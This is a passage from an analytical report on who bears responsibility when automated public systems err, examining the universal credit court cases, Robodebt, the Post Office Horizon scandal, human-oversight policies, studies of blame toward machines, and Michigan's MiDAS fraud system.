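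Nor did she accept that the computer could not cope. The program already handled a huge number of facts about each household, and officials had amended the rules many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". Weekends and bank holidays are known years in advance, even at Easter. The change she had in mind was roughly this:

```
if   a claimant's usual payday is the last day of the assessment period
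and  that day is a weekend or bank holiday
and  two roughly equal wages arrive in one period
then count the second wage in the next period
```

(The exact dates vary, and she accepted that this might not solve every case.)

The department's own papers also counted against it. They contained no sign that anyone had told ministers about early wages when the scheme was being designed. But when a minister worried in 2012 that claimants might arrange to be paid in large bonuses to get more benefit, officials replied that they were working on ways to flag unusual changes in income. The officials evidently thought a program could notice odd patterns of pay when the aim was to stop claimants from profiting from them.

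The problem affected an uncertain number of people, possibly as many as 85,000, and would continue for as long as they claimed. It also undermined the purpose of universal credit, which was to make work pay. Johnson said she had been much more financially stable when she did not work. The government suggested that the women ask their employers for a different payday, but two had already asked and been refused. All three judges found that the minister's refusal to act was irrational.

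The judges did not calculate the cost per person. If 85,000 people were affected, £7.35 million comes to about £86 each, less than the price of one lost allowance. Correcting each case once by hand would take 127,500 hours, or about 80 staff working full-time for a year. If only 10,000 were affected, a rebuild would cost £735 each, but the manual work would fall to 15,000 hours, or nine or ten staff. Manual work grows with each case, whereas changing a program costs about the same however many people benefit. An organisation that says a problem affects too few people to justify automation but too many to handle by hand ought to produce figures for both options.

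Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with Rose, said the argument for bright lines would be just as valid in an office without computers. That seems right, so the computer added little to the defence. A paper office could also have refused to move a wage from one month to another, and it would have had to justify the refusal.

### What the correction took

The government did not appeal, and new regulations came into force on 16 November 2020, less than five months after the judgment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) forecast no significant impact on the public sector and put the number affected at less than 1% of working claimants.

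At first staff made the corrections by hand and relied largely on claimants to report that the program had counted two wages. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) record its concern that many people would therefore miss out. The committee asked the department to publish how many people needed a correction and how many received one. The minister, Will Quince, replied that the department did not have the data and could act so quickly only because it expected the numbers to be small.

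The weekly figures in *Universal Credit* (Quince, 2021), an answer to Parliament, add up to 5,406 corrections in the first 14 weeks, and probably include some people more than once. The total could mean that 85,000 was much too high, or that many of those affected did not know they had to ask. It is hard to tell without the figures the committee wanted.

The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that represented three of the women, dates the automatic correction to August 2021 in *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*. The system found the second wage but staff still moved it, according to *Improvements to the Universal Credit system* (2021), a notice from the payroll profession's institute, CIPP. By April 2026 the program corrected most cases by itself and left staff a small number that involved irregular pay, according to the minister Stephen Timms in *Universal Credit*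 (2026).

The department automated most of the work within about 14 months of losing the case. The change may have been expensive, but the system kept working. Courts and managers should be cautious about an organisation's claims about what its software cannot do, especially when it would rather not change the software.

### A larger loss and the opposite result

Sharon Pantellerisco's employer paid her to care for her grandmother, who has dementia. She worked 16 hours a week at the minimum wage for adults, then £8.21 an hour, and her pay came every four weeks. The Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) concerns the benefit cap, a limit on the total a household can receive. To encourage work, the regulations lift the cap for anyone who earns enough in an assessment period. They set the amount by starting from 16 hours a week at the minimum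 wage and converting this to a monthly figure. CPAG's *Universal credit, benefit cap and those paid 4 weekly* gives the two sums that mattered:

```
needed in a month:      16 hours × £8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23
her pay for four weeks: 16 hours × £8.21 × 4       = £525.44
```

She worked the 16 hours every week, but her earnings fell £43.79 short in eleven periods out of twelve. In the twelfth she had two paydays, so the cap did not apply. Each capped month cost her about £490, or roughly £5,400 over a year, eleven times the loss in Johnson's case.

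The High Court judge thought her claim was even stronger than Johnson's, because the problem arose nearly every month. The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. Underhill, who had also sat in *Johnson*, wrote the judgment and called the similarity between the cases "superficial". In August 2022, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

In his view, Johnson's difficulty had nothing to do with the basic design of universal credit. Her employer paid her monthly, as the designers had assumed most employers would, but a wage occasionally landed in the wrong period because the banks were closed. Moving it to the right period restored what the designers intended. Pantellerisco's pay, by contrast, followed a different cycle from the scheme's. Ministers had deliberately replaced an older test based on hours worked with one based on money received in a calendar month, and both Houses of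 Parliament had approved the regulations.

The judges also had no worked-out solution to adopt. When they asked Pantellerisco's lawyer what the rule should be, he proposed going back to counting hours, which would have reversed the policy. The department could instead have counted pay that she had earned but not yet received. An official warned that this would cause trouble for people with changing pay patterns or several jobs, and the judges accepted that it might make awards unreliable. Underhill said a court should intervene if somebody showed it a straightforward solution, but nobody had.

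He also noted that the problem affected a narrow group, though probably a substantial number of people. Anyone who could increase their hours slightly, to 17 hours and 20 minutes a week on these figures, could avoid it. Pantellerisco could not work more because her grandmother's care plan fixed her hours. She was no longer capped once she eventually found a job with monthly pay.

| | Johnson | Pantellerisco |
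|---|---|---|
| Cause | A monthly wage arrives early | Pay covers four weeks, but the rule uses a month |
| Loss in a year | About £484 | About £5,400 |
| People affected | Possibly 85,000 | Unknown but substantial |
| What a solution would do to the scheme | Restore one wage per period | Weaken the rule that only money received counts, in the judges' view |
| Solution before the court | Move one wage to another period | None in any detail |
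| Result | Refusal to act was irrational | Refusal to act was lawful |

The main differences between these cases were whether a correction fitted the policy and whether the court could see that one would work. The amount of harm clearly did not decide them, since the woman who lost more money lost her case. Foreseeability did not decide them either, because anyone can work out that a year contains 13 four-week periods and only 12 months.

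The second of these differences may have been due partly to how the lawyers happened to argue the case. *UC*, Hall's article for CPAG's bulletin, suggests multiplying the weekly amount by 4, rather than multiplying it by 52 and dividing by 12, for anyone paid weekly, fortnightly or every four weeks. Under this rule, Pantellerisco would have needed £525.44, exactly what she received. The rule would still count only money received during a calendar month. Employers already report how often they pay people, although the department did not use this information in its calculator. Hall says the details of this proposal were not before the court.

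This fix might not work well for people who have two jobs on different pay cycles, but it looks about as simple as the correction in *Johnson* and seems unlikely to damage the scheme. Judges have good reason not to redesign a welfare system themselves. But a carer, unlike the department, does not know how the department's software works, so her failure to propose a good solution is weak evidence that none exists.

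The court's decision also does not settle whether the department had a good excuse, since a minister can make a poor decision that is still lawful. Meers mentions another claimant, Caine, whose monthly calculation did not cover the full annual rent, but who lost because the case did not meet the high legal threshold for irrationality.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a cruder calculation to demand money back. According to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services proposed it for the 2015 budget to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010. The scheme relied on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

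Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in all 26, including those in which she truthfully reported nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (an invented but plausible rule), the calculation produces this:

| | Each fortnight on benefit | Over 13 fortnights |
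|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$13,000 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$450 | A$5,850 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$0 |

Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefit and concealed it would have the same annual total and really would owe money. Payslips can show the difference between the two people, which the annual total cannot.

Averaging would have helped Johnson, because two wages in one month and none in the next average out at one a month. Averaging caused harm in Australia because the debt depended on when people had earned the money, which an annual total leaves out.

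Another important difference is that universal credit has to pay people something every month, so it can't wait for perfect information. The Australian department could have waited to send a bill until somebody had checked the debt.

The robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages roughly A$4,000 per person. By late 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal journal LSJ.

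The commission reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that people had suffered trauma on the chance that they might owe something. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that people knew of the conflict with social security law from the scheme's inception.

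In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, the largest from any class action in Australia. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the amount it had demanded.

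The company that funded the robodebt class action appealed over its own payout in August (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September the Australian parliament passed a law (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*) that protects about 125,000 people from paying tax on their compensation or losing benefits because of it (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

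### When does inability excuse?

"The system cannot do that" is often true of a program with its present rules and inputs. It excuses the organisation that owns the program only if people could not reasonably have changed the program, worked around it or stopped using it. The three cases suggest four questions for deciding whether that is so.

**Was the failure foreseeable?** As Underhill said, nobody can predict every effect of a complicated scheme, and an organisation has a fair excuse for harm that a careful check would not have revealed. That excuse does not cover Robodebt, because many people claim benefits for part of a year and work for the rest, so uneven earnings were obviously to be expected among the people it checked. The universal credit problems were less obvious, but testing the program on a year's paydays would have revealed both.

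**How many people did it affect, and how badly?** Changing the program is worthwhile when many people are affected, and having staff handle cases individually is worthwhile when people lose a lot, even if there are few of them. Suppose correcting one of Pantellerisco's capped months took an hour and a half, the department's estimate for cases like Johnson's. The work would cost more than the £490 she lost only if the official's time cost over £326 an hour. For Johnson's £121, the threshold is about £81 an hour. The comparison is rough, because the money a claimant gains comes from taxpayers, but it gives some idea of whether the effort would be excessive.

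The organisation has the programmers and the records, so it should have to estimate what it would cost to make a narrow correction, to rebuild the system completely, and to handle the affected cases manually instead. If a correction would undo a choice that legislators made for good reasons, that also counts against it. This was the best part of the government's case against Pantellerisco, but an organisation that makes this argument needs to show that the correction would undo that choice.

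An excuse that was good at first gets weaker once people know about the harm. Johnson and Woods began their cases in April 2018, and the department started correcting awards 31 months later. A committee of MPs raised the problem of four-weekly pay and the benefit cap in March 2019, and the department said it was considering the issue. In October 2024 an MP asked about four-weekly pay more generally, and Timms (2024), in *Parliamentary Written Question*, answered that the department had not assessed the impact of changing assessment periods or payment structures. An organisation also can't preserve its excuse by ignoring complaints, as the British Post Office did for years with complaints about its accounting software.

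These questions suggest who has to prove what, though they don't produce a score. If nobody knew of the failure or could have foreseen it, inability is a good excuse, though the organisation may still owe compensation. If someone did know or could have foreseen it, the organisation has to show that every practical remedy would cost too much relative to the harm it would prevent. The standard should be higher when the organisation could have avoided the harm by doing nothing, as the Australian government could have with Robodebt.

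By this test, the minister had no excuse in Johnson's case once the women had revealed the problem. Pantellerisco's case is less clear. In 2019 the department could reasonably ask for time to study the problem, but years later it would need to explain what is wrong with Hall's formula or a similar one, which its win in court does not do.

The call-centre worker who tells the hospital patient "the system can't do that" may have a complete excuse, but her managers don't, because they can change the system.

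## Who gets blamed in practice?

People with very little control over a machine can be blamed for what it did. Claimants shout at call-centre workers who have no power to change their files. In Britain, hundreds of people got criminal records after being blamed for what a machine did.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a *moral crumple zone* as a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology.

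One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They decided there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

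This time the operators lacked a reading that the automatic system had. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was mainly due to human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant, but also said that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had told staff to cut corners when testing valves. In such reports, "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

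Official rules can set up a crumple zone in advance. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under certification rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. But people are bad at taking over suddenly, and their skills fade when a machine does most of the flying. This happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft.

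Elish doesn't clear the pilots of blame. They could have recovered by lowering the nose, a basic principle of flying, but one of them kept raising it. So the concept covers two wrongs: blaming someone who did nothing wrong, and blaming someone who made a real mistake as if nobody else had.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the public didn't hear about the accidents until almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the rush after a well-publicised disaster. The largest British case doesn't fit that pattern, because people were blamed one at a time, with little publicity, for more than a decade.

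### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Most branches belonged to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who ran them under contract. Horizon was far larger than a rule engine and decided nobody's guilt, but the calculation that ruined people was simple:

```
expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out
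shortfall     = expected cash − cash counted in the branch
```

Any error in the recorded amounts produced a shortfall that looked just like theft. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 when the screen failed to clear. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so it showed a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later found that the same fault had affected dozens of other branches.

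After a change in 2005, sub-postmasters could not record on the screen that they disputed a shortfall. To keep trading, they had to pay the amount or accept it as a debt. Their contract made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness, but the Post Office held them responsible for unexplained losses too. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

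The Post Office deployed Horizon and was also the supposed victim, the investigator and usually the prosecutor, because English law lets organisations bring their own prosecutions. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, gives a figure of over 700, which probably leaves out cases that other bodies prosecuted.

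Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Either sub-postmasters had suddenly become much less honest, or the new software was catching thieves the old methods had missed, or the software was wrong. Investigators could have tested the first two explanations by looking for the missing money.

In 2019, in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The first volume of the report from Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version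 of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the fiction that the system's data was always accurate.

| | What they could see | What they could change | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-postmasters (operators) | Their own transactions and the shortfall | Almost nothing | Debts, dismissal, convictions and in some cases prison |
| Post Office (deployer) | Complaints from branches across the country | Whether to pursue the debts and prosecute | A court defeat and a public inquiry |
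| Fujitsu (designer) | Records of the system's faults | The software, and the branch accounts | A public inquiry and pressure to help pay |

In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the convictions. The law left out about 100 sub-postmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted over benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported delays in reviewing those cases.

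*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that 87% of compensation claims had been settled by October 2026, for more than £1.7 billion. Fujitsu had no legal duty to contribute, but accepted in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to do so. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that in June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately".

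Lloyd also reports an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. One such program, Capture, was much closer to a simple system. The Labour peer Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that it ran from floppy disks on separate computers. He said the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction, although the person convicted had already died. He complained that the Post Office was still arguing "that the computer cannot be wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

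### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" until somebody shows otherwise.

A 1984 law required anyone using a computer's output as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Post Office had argued for the repeal, and the Law Gazette describes the concern that prosecutions might fail merely because the evidence did not meet technical requirements.

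Defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. In practice, though, sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault before they could make the prosecution produce evidence about faults, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records.

It is less clear how many convictions the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its writer's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. According to DIGIT, the government holds that the injustices came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have prevented. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it similarly held that the Post Office had effectively sought to reverse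 the burden of proof by insisting that Horizon was reliable and leaving defendants to prove that no money was missing.

Lawyers rarely need to quote a rule that everyone in court takes for granted, so the fact that nobody quoted this one proves little. Under the old law, somebody would have had to vouch for Horizon in each contested case, and the defence could have questioned that person. This would have helped most when the prosecutor honestly trusted the software and had never checked it, since a prosecutor who was hiding known faults might have vouched for it anyway.

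The ministry asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested that any reform should cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back the 1984 rule, then withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a narrower one, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew that too, after the minister indicated a preference for changing the rules of court procedure.

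The presumption survived both debates. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, told the Lords that France, Germany and India all demand more proof that computer evidence is reliable. He said their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt", according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron, another supporter of reform, asked how defendants could challenge a system they had no proper access to. A new presumption would not give them that access unless courts also made the software's owners hand over its fault records.

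### People who are told to supervise a machine

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to check them. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They tend to defer to a machine's advice, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. The policies therefore provide false reassurance. They make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, and they let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the staff who use them.

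The benefits office shows how this can happen even with a careful supervisor. Suppose the office requires a clerk's approval for every sanction, but she has only the information the program has. She can't pick out the hospital patients either, so if she follows the most accurate rule, she approves every sanction. The office makes the same 100 mistakes as before, but the clerk is now on record as having approved each one.

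Green's case is strongest against policies that merely add a person to the process. The bail research described earlier partly supports him, because most judges in one city did worse when they overruled the score. But a few did better, and the Wisconsin trial gave no reason to prefer the score alone. Oversight can help if the person has facts that the system lacks, enough time to use them and the power to change the result. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool.

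### How organisations pass blame along

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, combined a review of 15 papers with interviews with 27 professionals who work on AI from a technical, legal or social angle. They group the ways in which accountability moves away from the people who ought to bear it under four headings:

- *Blame deflection*: companies use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to pass responsibility to users, suppliers or the system.
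- *Automation bias*: people defer to the system and stop thinking for themselves.
- *Anthropomorphism*: people treat the system as if it were a person who could be at fault.
- *Nominal responsibility*: somebody is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene.

The clerk who approves the sanctions is a clear example of nominal responsibility. An engineer in the study compared the first pattern to Boeing blaming a supplier, and said AI developers might likewise point out that they were using someone else's component.

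These interviews are about AI, and they record what professionals think organisations do, not what the researchers observed. The number of passages under each heading doesn't measure how common the behaviour is. Some of the professionals may also be too optimistic about older software. One AI engineer said that in traditional development it is clear when, for example, line 300 of a file caused a problem, whereas AI makes it hard to point to anyone. Horizon was traditional software, yet sub-postmasters took many years to get its faults acknowledged, because the organisations that could look for the faulty line did not want to tell them about it.

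Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangements change. That may be true where nobody can identify the person running a system, but it would be a poor description of the Post Office, which could have asked Fujitsu for the records at any time.

### Whom do ordinary people blame?

Researchers usually study blame by giving people a short story about an accident and asking how much each party deserves. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) used stories in which two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

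Soon after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. According to Elish, investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software controlled the car.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) comes closer to the scoring tools in this report. It describes two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI program about as much as a human who did the same task, and thought both had caused the outcome to an equal degree. But they assigned humans more responsibility for present duties and future conduct. They wanted both the AI and the human to justify their decisions.

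People may also excuse humans when there is a machine to blame. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), using Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved. If that carried over to offices, an organisation could avoid some blame by describing its program as an independent decision-maker.

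People probably assign less blame to simple tools than to more sophisticated ones. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared warning systems in cars. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system when AI powered the warning, but not when the system was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both as tools. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants blamed a robot with no autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. The evidence is mixed, though, because another study cited in that paper found that people gave more responsibility to partners who seemed less capable of acting for themselves.

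| Study | What the participants judged | Did they blame the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Cars with shared control | Yes, but less when a human also made a mistake |
| Lima and colleagues | An AI program for bail decisions | Yes, about as much as a human |
| Kneer and Christen | An autonomous weapon | Yes, and they partly excused humans |
| Longin and colleagues | AI and mechanical warning systems | Only the AI systems |
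| Robot experiment in Stedtler and Leventi | Robots with and without autonomy | Mainly the autonomous ones |

Only the mechanical warning system is clearly a simple tool. The bail program could be one too, since a court's score may be just a sum of points. But the label "AI" may have changed the answers. An office that called its benefits rule "our AI" might attract less blame than one that called it a list of conditions.

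It is also uncertain what people mean when they blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima et al., 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Concerns about unfairness and harm made people blame designers and users more but had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. Some participants may therefore have meant that the machine was faulty, as we might blame a toaster for burning the toast. People can blame a machine in this sense and still blame its manufacturer.

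### Can opinions tell us what is fair?

These experiments help predict how juries, journalists and customers will react. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too easy on the makers of shared-control cars, and that regulators should set the safety standards instead. The survey answers alone don't show that the makers deserve more blame than they get, so this conclusion needs an independent argument for that claim.

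The stories given to participants also specify facts that people usually argue about, such as who made a mistake. They often leave out the managers who chose the system, so participants can't blame them. More useful experiments would keep the harm the same, vary what the operator could see and change, and test whether people blamed her less when she had less control. If they didn't, that would be good evidence of a crumple zone.

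Someone who follows Strawson might give popular opinion more weight, because they think responsibility depends on how people actually resent and forgive each other. But those practices include dropping a complaint on learning that it rested on a mistake. Stedtler and Leventi add that social power often affects who gets blamed. When someone without much standing objects to being treated badly, others may treat the objection as the problem. Sub-postmasters who insisted that the computer was wrong often heard that nobody else had complained. A survey of their villages in 2005 would have accurately recorded their neighbours' mistaken belief that they were thieves.

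## How should responsibility be divided between designers and deployers?

When one organisation builds a system and another uses it, each can blame the other for any harm, so dividing responsibility fairly requires a principle. Michigan's fraud-detection system for unemployment benefits is a good test of possible principles, because a state agency created it with the help of two companies, and all of them later told a federal court that they had not caused the harm.

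### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, partly to raise revenue. Judge David Lawson, who heard a lawsuit from some of the people it accused, wrote that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". His account in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* comes to this:

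```
if    the records of a claimant's pay and benefits don't match
then  send a questionnaire
if    no reply arrives within 10 days (14 by post)
or    the reply ticks one of certain boxes
then  record intentional fraud
      demand the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times as much
if    no appeal arrives within 30 days and the claimant doesn't pay
then  take tax refunds, then wages
```

Fraud had to be intentional, but MiDAS had no way to tell whether a claimant had acted intentionally. It treated a claimant who ticked the wrong box as guilty even if she also said she had made a mistake.

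Averaging also created some false mismatches. In the appeal ruling, reproduced on FindLaw, a dissenting judge gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS spread her earnings over the 13 weeks of the quarter, so she seemed to have earned $100 a week while on benefits. Robodebt averaged a whole year's income in the same way.

Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Ten months later the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account because a former employer had said that she left her job voluntarily. She did not answer it, and in May 2015 the agency recorded her case as fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she no longer wanted anything from it. Deleting them was careless, but it is not evidence that she had lied two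 years earlier.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the state acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings MiDAS made without human review were wrong. That figure does not apply to all of the agency's findings, though writers sometimes use it that way. At the time of the report, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings were false, and was still checking. Carr puts the final number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

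### The agency and its contractors

The agency deployed the system and also did part of the designer's work by supplying the rules. FAST Enterprises, a software company, turned those rules into a working program. It also agreed to produce templates for the letters, though witnesses disagreed about whether its staff helped write the text.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, helped the agency specify the system and then managed the project. It recommended spreading income over time when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable figures. It also told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such findings were too hard on claimants.

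Some of CSG's advice would have helped claimants. CSG wanted the questionnaire to state clearly that it was about fraud and to make people understand that they had to reply, but the agency's new form did neither. CSG also wanted an examiner to review each decision the system recommended. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so even this safeguard made it easier to agree with the computer than to disagree.

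| | What it could change | What it could find out | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | The rules, the forms and whether to use the system | How many letters came back and how many findings were wrong | Repayments and penalties |
| FAST | The code and the letter templates | That the rules treated silence as fraud | More than $51 million from the state since 2011 |
| CSG | Its advice and its management of the project | What the agency planned and how the system performed | Its fees |

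The figure for FAST comes from Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan’s unemployment system. Now, he’s struggling to fix it*, and probably covers much more than fraud detection.

### Control, knowledge and benefit

One principle is that responsibility belongs to whoever could have changed the outcome. In Michigan that is first the agency, which had the final say over the rules, as both companies emphasised. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Lawson did not think this cleared the companies. He compared CSG to a probation department that had recommended Alcoholics Anonymous meetings with religious content for an offender. An appeal court held that the department could be liable even though a judge made the order, because judges normally follow such recommendations. Similarly, the agency had hired CSG for its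 expertise and was likely to take its advice. Lawson found FAST's argument stronger because FAST may have had little influence over policy, but he left that question for a jury too.

Lack of control is a good reason to excuse people lower down. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected the debts, had no part in deciding who had committed fraud and could not stop a collection. Lawson dismissed the claim against her.

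The principle is easier for those at the top to abuse, because organisations can choose how to distribute control. If an agency controls the rules and a contractor controls the code, each can truthfully say that it could not have corrected the system alone. But either could have asked the other to help, so lacking sole control is a poor excuse for saying nothing.

Another principle is to divide responsibility according to who knew of the system's limits. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against its rules for finding fraud and that nobody had listened. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, had the power to change the system. She testified that she had been unaware of any issues with it, although the press had criticised it. If only actual knowledge counted, she would bear less responsibility than he would.

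We can avoid that result by asking what people should have known. Without a statistician's help, a manager could have picked ten unreviewed findings at random, investigated them properly, and found that about nine were wrong.

Designers and deployers also have access to different information. FAST's programmers could see that an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. The agency, unlike the programmers, could see that the post office was returning letters to Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, because she had moved. It therefore makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it was well placed to learn than to ask which knew more overall.

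A third principle is that whoever gains from a system should pay for the harm it causes. This seems fair when a company sells a risky product and strangers get hurt. It also points to a dangerous incentive in Michigan, where the agency stood to collect five times the disputed benefits from someone like Cahoo if she did not appeal. But benefit is a poor guide to who should have acted. Taxpayers gain from automation too, as do claimants who get their money faster, and few people would make them pay for its harms. The principle works better for deciding who should pay when everybody took care and somebody still suffered a loss.

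### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent them at the lowest cost. The aim is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions, whoever was at fault.

Suppose a benefits program will wrongly take $100,000 a year from people in hospital. Its designer could prevent this by adding and maintaining a hospital field for $20,000 a year. The office that uses the program could instead prevent it by phoning claimants first, for $60,000 a year. Each party cares only about its own costs.

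| Who must pay for the loss | What happens | Total cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so claimants bear it | Neither party acts | $100,000 |
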